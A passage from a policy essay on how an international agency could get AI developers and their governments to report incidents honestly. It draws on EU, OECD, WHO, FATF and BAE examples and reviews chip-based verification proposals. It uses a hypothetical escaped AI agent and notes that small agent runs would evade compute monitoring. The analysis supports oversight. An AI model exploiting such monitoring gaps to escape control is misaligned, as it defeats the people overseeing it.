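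Finally, a government can threaten the EU's wider economy. On 24 July 2026, President Trump announced an investigation of the EU's trade practices, complaining of unfair fines on American technology companies, as CBS News reported in *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. The investigation is based on Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which allows tariffs in response to foreign practices that American officials consider unfair.

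The AI Act does not seem to have been the target. Three days earlier, American lawmakers had sent a letter asking for a Section 301 investigation of two other EU laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulate competition and content on large online platforms. They argued that these laws fall disproportionately on companies such as Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). The Commission could not yet fine anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so the fines Trump complained about cannot have come from those rules.

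The investigation could still affect enforcement of the AI Act. The Next Web reports that Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July, and a fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could easily provoke the same response. Because the Commission also negotiates trade for all 27 member states, its officials have to weigh a penalty for one AI developer against possible tariffs on cars or wine. There is no public evidence that this has slowed the AI Office's work, but an agency with no responsibility for trade would be harder to pressure in this way.

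### Is the Act unfair to American companies?

Nagrath (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that American companies bear most of the cost of complying, while Chinese companies can spend the money on research instead. The article was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington. Of the 12 developers whose models have probably crossed the 10²⁵ threshold, seven are American and one is European. American chatbots get more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, and Chinese ones get 0.03%.

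Nagrath also objects to calculating fines from a company's worldwide turnover. Microsoft's revenue in its 2025 financial year was $281.7 billion, including roughly $13 billion from its AI business. A maximum fine of 3% would be about $8.5 billion, or about 65% of the AI revenue.

The Commission has consistently denied that its technology rules single out American companies. Virkkunen has described the AI Act requests as going to developers around the world, which supports the Commission's position. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* also supports it, describing separate copyright questions sent to more than 30 AI companies.

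The market figures are weak evidence of bias, because any rule for the most powerful models will mostly affect the country that makes most of them. A Chinese developer offering comparable models in Europe would have the same duties. Nagrath's point about turnover is stronger, since a fine based on worldwide sales can be out of proportion to the part of the company that broke the rule, although a smaller fine might not deter a company of Microsoft's size. But this objection hardly applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn nearly all their money from AI.

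The AI Office has so far had little occasion to investigate a company that European governments want to protect, because only one European developer, Mistral, is likely to be above the threshold. Its treatment of Mistral after a serious incident would test its independence better than its treatment of OpenAI.

### The OECD's Hiroshima questionnaire

The OECD's arrangement grew out of talks among the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies. In 2023, when Japan chaired the group, the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct, named after the Hiroshima summit, for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD opened a framework through which companies can report how they follow the code. A company fills in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers online.

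The questions fall into seven groups:

1. how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks;
2. how it manages them and keeps its systems secure;
3. what it tells the public about its most advanced systems;
4. how it governs itself and handles incidents;
5. how it helps people recognise AI-generated content;
6. what safety research it does or pays for;
7. how its work serves wider human interests.

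The OECD published the first round of reports, from twenty organisations, in April 2025. The participants included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several large Japanese companies, such as Fujitsu, NEC and NTT. No Chinese developer took part. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so its companies had little reason to volunteer. Meta and xAI in the United States and Mistral in France did not take part either, so G7 membership did not guarantee that a country's leading developers would report.

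Nobody checks whether the companies' answers are true. The OECD collects and publishes them but has no inspectors, no right to see a company's logs and no power to impose fines. A reader can compare an answer with what journalists or former employees reveal, and a company that published a false one might be liable under consumer or securities law. But most answers are too general to prove false.

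Even when a company answers honestly, the framework is a poor way to learn what went wrong, because it covers how an organisation deals with incidents but does not require a list of them. The developer in the invented incident could truthfully describe its sandbox, its monitoring and its procedure for investigating failures without mentioning that an agent had got into a hospital supplier's systems. The questionnaire is useful for finding out what companies consider normal practice, and a new agency could use it to draft minimum standards.

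Companies write their answers without their home governments, but those governments influenced the questions because G7 governments worked with the OECD on the framework. The European Ombudsman found a stronger form of this problem with export credits, where the governments under review had helped to write the checklist.

### What direct reporting gains and loses

The EU and the OECD both avoid the home government, but they get very different information as a result:

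| | EU AI Office | OECD reporting framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Developers with general-purpose models on the EU market | Organisations that volunteer |
| What they answer | Questions that the AI Office can tailor to one incident | The same questions for everyone, mostly about practices |
| Who reads the answers | EU officials, under a duty of confidentiality | Anyone |
| Checks on the answers | Model evaluations, whistleblowers and fines | None by the OECD |
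| Home government's best way to interfere | Secrecy law, keeping models at home, threats of tariffs | Discouraging companies from taking part |

The main benefit of direct reporting for the AI Office is that it can tell the company what is missing from a report and get an answer from engineers who have seen the log. When an IAEA inspector doubts a declaration, by contrast, the government that wrote it decides how to reply. Direct reporting also avoids the months it can take for several ministries to clear a file.

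Direct reporting gives up the home government's power to compel companies. The AI Office cannot send police to an office in San Francisco to seize a server, and the threat of future fines would lose much of its force if a company decided to leave the European market. A home government may also know things the company does not, such as what government testers found or whether a foreign intelligence service has exploited a reported flaw. It has little reason to volunteer this information to a regulator it accuses of mistreating its companies.

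Direct reporting also relies on the company's own account of events. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the other organisations left traces on systern that the developers did not control, so the AI Office could compare the replies with that evidence. An agent that a developer stops inside the sandbox leaves no traces on outside systems. Euratom's direct reporting is easier to verify because its inspectors can measure the plutonium as well as read the operator's figures. The nearest equivalent for AI would be regular access to the developers' logs.

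The OECD gave up much more than the AI Office did by making its reporting entirely voluntary. In exchange, it publishes the answers, so a government in Africa or South America can read them as easily as an official in Brussels. The AI Office's file on the summer's break-ins is much more informative, but it is confidential, and a neighbouring country outside the EU has no right to see it. An international agency would need both the AI Office's right to ask and a duty, which neither body has, to warn every country at risk.

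## Incentives for developers and governments to report truthfully

A right to ask questions achieves little if the people who know the answers gain by hiding them. The model below covers whether a developer reports an incident to its home state and whether that state passes the report on. The model is only illustrative, and its numbers are invented because nobody has measured what AI developers and their home states stand to lose in these decisions. It still helps check whether a proposed remedy would change either decision.

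### The two reporting conditions

A developer that reports an incident loses L, which covers departing customers, lawsuits, fines for what the report reveals and secrets that reach competitors. A developer that hides the incident loses D if somebody finds out, which happens with probability p. Candour may also earn a reward, R, such as a lower fine. A developer that looks only at its expected costs will report if

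L ≤ p·D + R

Suppose that L, the loss from reporting honestly, is 100 and there is no reward for doing so. To deter concealment, D, the loss if it is discovered, must be at least 1,000 if the chance of discovery is 0.1, or 200 if the chance is 0.5. D includes all the consequences of discovery, even the lost customers and lawsuits that an honest report would also have caused.

The government bears only a share of the company's loss, s, through lost taxes, jobs and prestige. It also has a strategic cost of its own, K, such as revealing a weakness in a model that its armed forces use. With p', D' and R' as its own chance of discovery, penalty and reward, it passes the report on if

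sL + K ≤ p'·D' + R'

If s is 0.3 and K is 20, the government loses 0.3 × 100 + 20 = 50 by reporting truthfully. If it gets no reward for doing so, the penalty for shielding must be at least 500 to offset this loss when p' is 0.1, but only 100 when p' is 0.5.

The government will usually be less likely to be caught than the developer, because an agency may learn of an incident without being able to prove that the government knew. If the agency has a 0.5 probability of learning of the incident and, once it has, a 0.2 probability of proving that the government knew, the government's probability of being caught, p', is only 0.1. South Korea's government said it had not known about its scientists' laser enrichment, and nobody proved otherwise.

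The developer's decision also depends on what it expects the government to do with its report. Suppose that 80 of the 100 it would lose by reporting comes from the reactions of foreign customers, courts and competitors. If it trusts its ministry to keep the report secret, it risks only 20, so a penalty of 200 is enough even when p is 0.1. This is probably the best argument for shielding, since companies will tell a discreet government more. But secrecy leaves other countries without warning. Reducing the company's losses from foreign reactions would encourage it to report to its government without that drawback.

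Real officials are less calculating than the model assumes. Many report because the law requires it, and a government is made up of ministries with different interests. The model is most useful when someone is seriously tempted to report falsely.

### Tirole's colluding supervisor

The economist Jean Tirole analysed a similar problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1986 paper on collusion inside organisations. In his model, an owner employs a worker and a supervisor. The worker knows whether a job is easy or hard. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence of the job's difficulty, and can hide it but cannot forge it.

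Suppose the worker earns 10 extra when an easy job passes for a hard one. Evidence that the job was easy would cost the worker those 10, so the worker will offer the supervisor up to 10 in money or favours to hide it. The owner can prevent the deal by paying the supervisor at least 10 for the evidence. The owner can also reduce the amount at stake by tying the worker's pay less closely to results, but this weakens the worker's incentive to work hard.

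An AI agency corresponds to the owner, the home state to the supervisor and the developer to the worker. The comparison works well for evidence, because a ministry can withhold a log much more easily than it can invent one that would convince an engineer. It works less well for rewards, because an agency has little money to pay governments for honesty and the home state may have a seat on its board.

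The developer may not need to offer the government anything for its silence, since the government already shares the developer's loss. If it does offer something, such as a new data centre or early access to a model for the armed forces, the government loses that too by reporting truthfully. An offer worth 50 would double the government's loss to 100, and the penalty needed to deter silence would also double. The developer has 100 at stake, so it could still gain from making the offer. Such a bargain need not be corrupt or even explicit, because any government would like more investment from a company it has treated well.

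### When a heavier fine makes hiding more attractive

Fines can make a government less willing to pass on a report. Suppose a foreign regulator adds a fine of 200 for the faults a report reveals. L rises from 100 to 300, and the government's cost of passing the report on rises from 50 to 0.3 × 300 + 20 = 110. If p' is 0.5, the penalty needed for the government to report truthfully rises from 100 to 220.

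The fine itself covers half of that increase, because it will still be imposed if the truth comes out, and the government will then bear its 60. The agency must find the other 60 elsewhere. In general, a fine of F adds sF(1 − p') to the government's expected gain from hiding the report, which is more than zero unless discovery is certain.

A fine gives the home state the strongest reason to withhold a report when only a report abroad would trigger it, as with an EU fine on an American developer. The reason is weaker if the home state collects the money, because the country as a whole then loses much less. If the home state would fine the company whether or not the agency heard about the incident, passing on the report adds nothing to the company's loss.

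Penalties for hiding incidents can also discourage governments from reporting once a company has broken the rule. Suppose D is 1,000, but the developer hides an incident anyway and the ministry finds out later. Telling the agency would then cost the developer 1,000 instead of 100, and the government's own cost would rise from 50 to 320. A ministry that would have passed on an early report might therefore help the developer keep the incident hidden.

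An agency could encourage developers and governments to correct false reports by sharply cutting the penalty for those who do so before anyone asks. Some developers would then wait and confess only when discovery looked likely, so the discount should shrink the longer they wait. The fine for a fault that a developer reports should also be well below the fine for the same fault concealed, but it should stay above zero so that developers have a reason to prevent accidents as well as to report them.

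### Confidential handling by the agency

An agency can lower both L and K by restricting who reads a report. If confidential handling cut L to 60 and K to 10 in the example, the government's cost would fall from 50 to 28.

The best evidence that confidential reporting works comes from *Secrets in Global Governance*, a study of several international bodies by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson. They describe how governments often withhold useful information because others would act differently if they knew it. A competitor might copy a price, or a spy's target might stop using a telephone he learned was tapped. Carnegie and Carson suggest that an agency should sometimes keep the sensitive details secret and publish only its conclusions.

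In a 1998 trade dispute, Brazil accused Canada of subsidising its aircraft industry. Canada held back much of the information that could have helped to clear it, which made it look guiltier. The WTO later adopted special confidentiality procedures for a dispute over Boeing and Airbus, with stand-alone computers, a list of approved readers and heavily redacted public reports. *International Trade* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020) reports that reforms of this kind led governments to share more sensitive information with the WTO and increased trade cooperation in the industries concerned.

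After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, the IAEA encouraged governments to share their intelligence and protected it better. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found that members then shared more and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The Additional Protocol and greater suspicion after the Iraqi discovery may have caused part of the fall.

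These results do not transfer directly to a government that has to report on its own developer. Governments gave the IAEA intelligence mainly about other countries, and in a trade dispute, a government hands over its companies' figures because they might help it win. A government that reports an escaped AI agent usually gets no such benefit. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that secrecy makes no difference to a state that gains nothing from disclosure, because it will stay silent either way. In AI, confidential handling may therefore do more to encourage other governments to report what they know about a developer, which raises p', than to persuade the developer's own government to report.

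Letting agency staff read the full log might also help an honest home state. A government that removes details from a report is hard to believe, because everyone knows it has an interest in the outcome. If agency staff can check the government's summary against the full log and confirm it, the government can clear its developer of a false rumour without publishing the log. This is a reward for candour, R', but only for governments with fairly favourable facts to report.

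Confidential information can leak. One person the two researchers interviewed said that members of his organisation expected a few states known for cyber espionage to break into some of its systems. The arrangement was still useful because it kept everyone else out. That is less reassuring for AI, because the states most capable of breaking in probably include the developer's main rivals.

Secrecy can also protect a government that hid an incident. If an agency discovers this and keeps the discovery confidential, the government suffers no embarrassment, and D' falls along with L and K. An agency should therefore keep a company's technical details secret but publish the fact that a government withheld them. It also has to warn other countries about the type of failure, which will sometimes let them guess the company. The agency should not promise complete confidentiality, because it could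 not keep that promise and still do its job.

### Unofficial sources: SARS and COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) can act on information that does not come from a government. This raises p', the chance that an attempt to hide an outbreak will fail. Counter-notification at the WTO has a similar effect, but only other governments can use it.

The WHO's power grew out of the SARS epidemic. People in southern China began falling ill with a new form of pneumonia in November 2002. China told the WHO about the outbreak in February 2003, after rumours had reached the agency. That April a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had many more cases than the health ministry admitted. Within weeks, the government dismissed the health minister and sharply raised its case count.

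China had no clear duty under the WHO's rules to report SARS, because the International Health Regulations then required reports only of cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO members revised the regulations in 2005, and governments must now report any event that may be an international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO may also use reports from other sources, such as doctors and the press, and ask the government concerned to verify them. The government has 24 hours to give a first reply. If it refuses the WHO's help and the danger is great enough, the WHO may tell other countries what it knows.

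COVID-19 tested the new rules. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found a public notice about cases of pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health authorities. The WHO asked the government for information the next day and received it on 3 January. The unofficial route revealed the outbreak quickly, but it was much less useful for learning the most important facts, such as how easily the disease spread between people. Chinese officials publicly confirmed such spread only on 20 January. Carnegie and Carson (2023) write in *Scared to Share* that China appears to have waited weeks to report key milestones in the early spread.

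Unofficial sources also depend on people who take risks. According to Carnegie and Carson, a Chinese laboratory had to close the day after it published the virus's genetic sequence, which helped scientists elsewhere develop tests. They also describe an Egyptian scientist in Saudi Arabia who lost his job after raising the alarm about MERS, a related disease. If governments punish people who speak, p' will fall again, whatever the agency's rules allow.

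The other weakness is that the regulations contain no sanctions for late reporting, and raising p' achieves little when D' is close to zero. An honest report can also badly hurt a country's economy, because other countries may respond with travel bans and trade restrictions. South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and many governments banned travellers from southern Africa within days. Those bans gave the next government to find a variant a reason to delay reporting it, just as a heavy fine on a developer discourages prompt reporting.

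An AI agency would benefit from the right to use unofficial sources and a 24-hour deadline for governments to answer its questions. It could then ask a developer's home state about a rumoured incident, and everyone could see if the state did not answer in time. The agency would still need whistleblowers or access to logs to find incidents that nobody outside the developer had noticed.

### Grey lists and the price of a bad reputation

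The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created, sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It keeps a public "grey list" of countries that have serious weaknesses in their rules but have agreed to fix them. Countries that do not cooperate can end up on a harsher "black list". The grey list does not formally restrict payments, but banks and investors tend to treat listed countries as riskier, and some leave.

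Grey-listing raises D', the penalty a government faces. It also avoids much of the difficulty with p', because reviewers assess a country's laws and how well its authorities apply them, and do not have to catch anyone laundering money. An AI agency could similarly list a country for having no reporting law or keeping inspectors out, without proving that it hid an incident. The American threat to delist Chinese companies also worked this way. Some proposals for an AI agency would have it certify countries.

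The best-known estimate of the effect of grey-listing comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund staff paper covering 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. Using a statistical method that selects the relevant controls from a long list, such as interest rates and growth, the paper found that inflows of foreign capital fell on average by 7.6% of quarterly GDP when a country was grey-listed. A country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, would receive about $1.9 billion less in a quarter.

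A newer paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), estimates a much smaller fall of between 1.3% and 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million in the same example. Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of the announcement from what banks had already done in anticipation, so part of the difference may come from asking a narrower question. Several earlier studies found little or no effect. The newer range is probably safer to plan with, and a loss of that size would still concern a finance minister.

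If listing a country raised borrowing costs across its economy, its finance ministry would have a reason to argue with the officials who wanted to protect the developer. Finance ministries resist export subsidies in much the same way.

But the evidence is weakest for the countries that matter most in AI. The IMF paper left out China because of its size and other unusual features, and the United States was not in the sample. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the effect was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in economies more open to trade. Banks can stop dealing with a small country far more easily than with the United States. An AI grey list might therefore work on a country that hosts data centres for foreign developers but have little effect on the developers' home states. Buyers of AI services might react more strongly than banks to a warning about a particular country's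 models, though nobody has tested this.

Grey-listing also rewards changes that reviewers can see, so a government could pass an excellent reporting law and then seldom enforce it. Lagarda and Verastegui note that their results measure pressure on governments and do not show that money laundering fell. They also found that only 40% to 70% of lost inflows returned after a country left the list, perhaps because banks find it expensive to rebuild relationships they have ended. A government that expects to recover only half of its losses has less reason to reform. An AI agency should make it easy for buyers and investors to see when a country has fixed its problems.

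### OECD peer review and the BAE inquiry

In peer review, officials from other countries question a government about how it keeps an agreement, then publish what they think of the answers. The process relies on embarrassment, so it mostly raises D', though the questions may also raise p' a little. Britain's treatment of BAE Systems, its largest defence contractor, is a useful test because BAE, unlike the state laboratory in South Korea, was a private company with shareholders and foreign competitors.

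Britain had joined the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, which requires countries to prosecute companies that bribe foreign officials. Article 5 bars national economic interest and relations with other states from influencing these cases. On 14 December 2006, Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped its inquiry into BAE's sales of military aircraft to Saudi Arabia under the Al Yamamah contract. The official reason was national security, because Saudi Arabia had threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism.

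Officials from the convention's 36 member countries sat on the OECD's Working Group on Bribery at the time. In March 2007 the group repeated its "serious concerns" and ordered a further examination of Britain, according to the OECD (2007). Transparency International's *UK actions on Saudi defence contract are blow to Anti-Bribery Convention* (2007) reports that in June the British government publicly admitted withholding key information from the group.

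The examination was thorough but depended heavily on what Britain chose to provide. The OECD's *United Kingdom* (2008) reports that examiners from Canada and France sent 125 questions. Britain returned a substantial memorandum that did not say which question each passage answered, so the examiners struggled to see what was missing. They asked for the question numbers but did not get them. Many questions, including some about the BAE case, went unanswered.

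Much of the missing information came from a lawsuit by two campaign groups, the Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT) and The Corner House, over the decision to stop the inquiry. They won in the High Court on 10 April 2008 but lost in the House of Lords on 30 July, according to CAAT's *International watchdog criticises cancellation of BAE investigation* (2008). The case still forced the government to release internal papers.

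In some of these papers, from December 2005, the Attorney General's office reminded ministers of Article 5, and ministers replied that it might not apply at such an early stage. They then wrote at length about the investigation's effect on British business and on relations with Saudi Arabia. Britain's March 2007 note to the OECD group had not mentioned this exchange. Leaving it out was filtering, because the group was asking whether such considerations had influenced the case.

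None of this proves that the security reason was a pretext. Prime Minister Tony Blair acknowledged in a December 2006 note that Article 5 ruled out economic arguments, and he based his request on national security. He also mentioned in the note the "critical difficulty" that the inquiry was causing for talks on the sale of Typhoon fighter aircraft. The examiners did not decide whether Article 5 allows an exception for national security. They argued that when a government has both a permitted and a forbidden reason for dropping a case, prosecutors should examine the permitted one very strictly.

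The examiners thought that examination was thin. Hardly anyone considered responses to the Saudi threat other than ending the inquiry. The Serious Fraud Office never consulted the security services directly and relied instead on the British ambassador to Saudi Arabia, who seemed to have been involved in the aircraft negotiations. In the model, such a government puts a very high value on K and does not let a disinterested person check it. An AI agency could ask that an official with no responsibility for the developer's commercial success confirm any claim that a report would endanger national security.

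In its final report, in October 2008, the group said it was "disappointed and seriously concerned". It asked Britain for quarterly written progress reports and warned that foreign business partners and development banks might start checking British companies more carefully. The warning worked like a mild version of the grey list. Peer review did not revive the Saudi inquiry, but in 2010 Britain passed a new Bribery Act, which the group had been requesting in some form for a decade. It is hard to say how much peer review contributed to the act, because British law reformers and campaigners had wanted one too.

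The largest penalty came from the United States. BAE pleaded guilty there to conspiracy, including conspiring to make false statements about its anti-bribery programme, and was fined $400 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BAE Systems PLC Pleads Guilty and Ordered to Pay $400 Million*. It did not plead guilty to bribery. PBS's *BAE Will Pay $450 Million to Settle Long-Running Bribery Case* (2010) reports that the American charge related to the Saudi deal and smaller deals with the Czech Republic and Hungary, and that BAE agreed to pay nearly $50 million in Britain.

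The fine penalized the company and not the government that had stopped the inquiry. Foreign prosecutions may even have given Britain a reason to withhold help, given the earlier calculation about fines. The OECD found that other members of the convention had asked Britain for legal assistance with their own Saudi investigations and had not received it by October 2008. Britain had not adequately explained the delay, so its motive remains unknown.

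### Combining the instruments

The penalty that would keep a government honest is (sL + K − R') / p'. Using the same invented starting point as before, with a low chance of discovery, the instruments have quite different effects:

| Change | Government's cost after any reward | p' | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.1 | 500 |
| Confidential handling cuts L to 60 and K to 10 | 28 | 0.1 | 280 |
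| Candour earns a reward worth 20 | 30 | 0.1 | 300 |
| Unofficial sources raise the chance of discovery | 50 | 0.3 | 167 |
| All three | 8 | 0.3 | 27 |

Better detection helps most here, partly because of the numbers chosen. It also has a practical advantage, because an agency can improve its sources without the home state's agreement, while a penalty requires other governments to impose it. Combining the changes matters more than any one of them. Few governments would impose a penalty of 500 on the United States or China, but a penalty of 27 might be no more than a critical public report and the loss of some early warnings from other countries.

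An international agency could reward truthful reporting by sending its fullest accounts of foreign incidents only to governments that report their own, much as export credit agencies exchange answers to one another's questions. Governments would then benefit regularly from being candid. The agency would still have to send urgent warnings to every country, because the people at risk in a secretive country did not choose its policy.

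With L at 60 and the same rise in the developer's own chance of discovery, the penalty needed to keep the developer honest also falls, from 1,000 to 200. A lower penalty also helps with late reports, since a ministry that discovers a hidden incident has less to protect its developer from.

These changes would not be enough if K were very large. If the government put its strategic loss at 500 even with confidential handling, the necessary penalty would be 1,660 after all three changes. An agency is unlikely to impose that on a great power. It would do better to check whether the loss is really that large and, if it is, accept a report that openly omits the military secret.

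## How proposals for an international AI agency deal with home governments

Researchers have published several designs for an international AI agency. The designs differ in how much they leave to the developer's home state, and the one governments would probably accept most easily leaves the most to that state.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. Developers would report to their own national regulator. Before training a large model, for example, a company would need a licence and would have to describe its data, training method and planned hardware. The organisation would check that each country's laws met international standards and that its regulator could enforce them.

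Under the proposal by Trager and colleagues, the organisation's staff would not normally inspect the leading AI companies. Trager and colleagues worry that inspectors would learn technical secrets and spread them, so they expect countries with advanced developers to supervise those developers themselves. Smaller countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. The organisation would therefore see more of the companies in those countries than of the leading developers. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared its inspections to those of a lift company and said that a sign showing the building's owner had inspected the lift might not have the same credibility.

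A country would gain certification in two steps, or three in the stricter version:

1. It passes laws that match the international standards.
2. It shows that its regulator gets results, much as the FATF judges whether a country's money-laundering rules work in practice.
3. In the stricter version, it also writes trade restrictions into its own law. It bans imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and stops exporting advanced chips to those countries.

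Sanctions are often weak because each government would rather leave the punishing to another. The third step makes punishment the default, so a government that wants to spare an offender has to change its own law and risk its own certification.

Aviation best shows how a country would lose certification. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well countries supervise their airlines and publishes the results. If the American aviation regulator finds that a country falls short of the international standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. The airlines can return once the country fixes the problem. After a 2016 audit found a serious concern in Kyrgyzstan, experts from four countries went there to train staff, and the country resolved the concern.

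This procedure works better on a government that supervises badly than on one that hides things. Auditors can see that a regulator has too few engineers, but not that it received an incident report and buried it. The organisation might also keep a register of who owns advanced chips and where they are, which could reveal a data centre that a government had not mentioned, but not what had happened inside it. The design also leaves out AI that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services, so a government could shield an embarrassing project by putting it under military authority.

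### A country that others cannot do without

Suppose a country hosts a leading developer and also makes chips that other countries need. The United States comes closest, although its chip designers depend on factories in Taiwan. Suppose also that a whistleblower reveals that the country's officials held back reports of several escaped AI agents, and the organisation then withdraws certification from the country.

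Other members would have to stop importing products that rely on American AI. European companies would lose most of the chatbots they use. The ban would also cover ordinary goods made with the help of American AI. Refusing to export chips would do little harm to a country whose own companies design them, and that country could retaliate by withholding chips from everyone else.

Many governments would probably change their laws rather than lose certification. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key state left, others might follow until the stricter version of the agreement collapsed, and perhaps the whole agreement with it. The threat of losing certification is therefore most credible against countries whose AI the others can do without.

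A narrower penalty would be more credible. In 2015, after a plane from Sharm el Sheikh crashed in the Sinai desert, Britain stopped flights to and from that airport but let other flights to Egypt continue. An AI agency could similarly suspend certification only for a developer's new models until inspectors had seen the missing logs. Importers could keep using the older models, and the developer would have a strong reason to ask its government to let inspectors see the logs.

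### Chips as a reward for cooperation

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency that would monitor companies and data centres as well as national rules, and might eventually inspect them. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to cooperate, because its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. The NPT similarly ties nuclear exports to IAEA safeguards.

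Chips are a useful reward because they go out of date within a few years, so a country can't buy a lifetime's supply and then expel the inspectors. The restriction would also be narrow, since Belfield estimates that it would affect about one in 400,000 chips. Only a few countries would have to enforce it, because the supply chain runs mainly through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and a single company controls many of its steps.

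A government that hid something would not receive its next shipment until it complied. Refusing to let inspectors in would be enough to trigger the penalty, as with the American threat to delist Chinese companies.

Offering chips as a reward works well on a country that imports them, such as the United Arab Emirates, but badly on the two most important home states. The United States would help decide who received the chips. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory cut off American companies, but Belfield attributes their cooperation with today's export controls partly to their alliance with Washington, so they would be unlikely to use those controls against the United States.

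Belfield expects China to stay outside at first because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to the existing controls and Western fears of espionage. Joining would give China a way to buy chips that it can't buy now. That incentive will weaken as Chinese chip factories improve, and it would weaken for every country if developers found ways to train strong models with far fewer chips.

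Countries that depend on American technology may also doubt that Washington would withhold chips only for safety reasons. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026), an Atlantic Council brief, describes a fear among allies that the United States could switch off AI systems to force a diplomatic agreement. An agency whose findings controlled the chip trade would have to be visibly independent of the American government to overcome that fear.

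### Checks that work on a dishonest government

Both designs need a way to discover what a government has left out of its reports. Baker, Kulp and colleagues looked for methods that would work even against a state determined to hide a violation in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Scher and Thiergart imagine states that spend billions of dollars on cheating in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They assume strong political will for an agreement and some participation by the monitored state, but they don't assume that the state tells the truth.

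A check that doesn't need a government's honesty may still need its permission:

| Check | What the home state must allow | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Entry to data centres | Technically feasible now |
| Security features inside chips record their work | Use of approved chips | Needs years of development |
| Separate devices tap the data passing between chips or measure their power use | Installation beside the chips | Needs research and large-scale manufacture |
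| Inspectors interview staff | Access to employees | Available now, but skilled liars may escape notice |
| Staff report violations through a whistleblower programme | Regular private contact with inspectors, for the programme to work well | Available now, but reliability is unclear |
| Other countries' intelligence agencies investigate | Nothing | In use now, but outsiders can't easily check the findings |

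Intelligence gathering is the only method that needs no cooperation from the home government, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries could rely on the United States to watch China, and on China to watch the United States. Each would have good reason to watch the other, but not always to report what it finds. An intelligence service that discovers how a rival's AI agent escaped may keep quiet to protect its source or to use the flaw itself.

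Chip-based checks work rather like nuclear accounting. A data centre with 10,000 chips, for example, can supply 7.2 million chip-hours of work in 30 days. The developer declares what it ran, and inspectors repeat randomly chosen pieces of that work on computers both sides trust. Power meters help them estimate how hard the chips were working. If confirmed work accounts for 7.1 million chip-hours, only 100,000 are left, far too few to train a leading model in secret. A false declaration should either fail to reproduce or leave too many chip-hours unexplained.

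This would be a strong check on secret training, but it would probably miss the invented incident. If the escaped agent ran on 64 chips for nine hours, it used 576 chip-hours, or less than 0.01% of the total. No power meter would reliably detect that. Baker and colleagues limit their study to work that occupies thousands of chips for months. They think security features inside chips, or taps on the data between them, might allow checks on smaller uses.

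Even a record of every calculation would not show that a manager had ignored a warning. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, calls this kind of difficulty a "last mile" problem. He argues that inspectors could probably track the world's ten largest data centres but might find it very hard to tell whether a company had disabled an important safety feature.

Employees are more likely to know about incidents that a government wants to hide. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. To hide an incident, a government would need everyone who knew about it to stay silent. Fewer people will probably know as AI does more of the developers' work, and a government can limit a secret project to a small, closely watched group.

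The hardware a treaty would need may be years away. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought secure chips that could report their own location were at least two years away. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware methods in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that those a treaty would need most were the least mature. Built-in meters to count a chip's calculations still required basic development. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for that work, and another four years before enough of the new chips were in use.

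Power monitoring, one of the simpler methods, can already find large facilities, though it can't by itself distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer trying to disguise its work.

Ansari argues that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can tell when somebody has tampered with it. This seems the right standard for shielding, because a broken seal at least gives the agency something to ask about. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

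Neither of the two verification studies covers how to punish a state that fails the checks. An agency can establish the facts and its members can still disagree about how to respond. Brundage points out that few people doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran's nuclear programme, yet countries still went to war over it.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

The newest proposal comes from a government. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The outline in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) has four parts:

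- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
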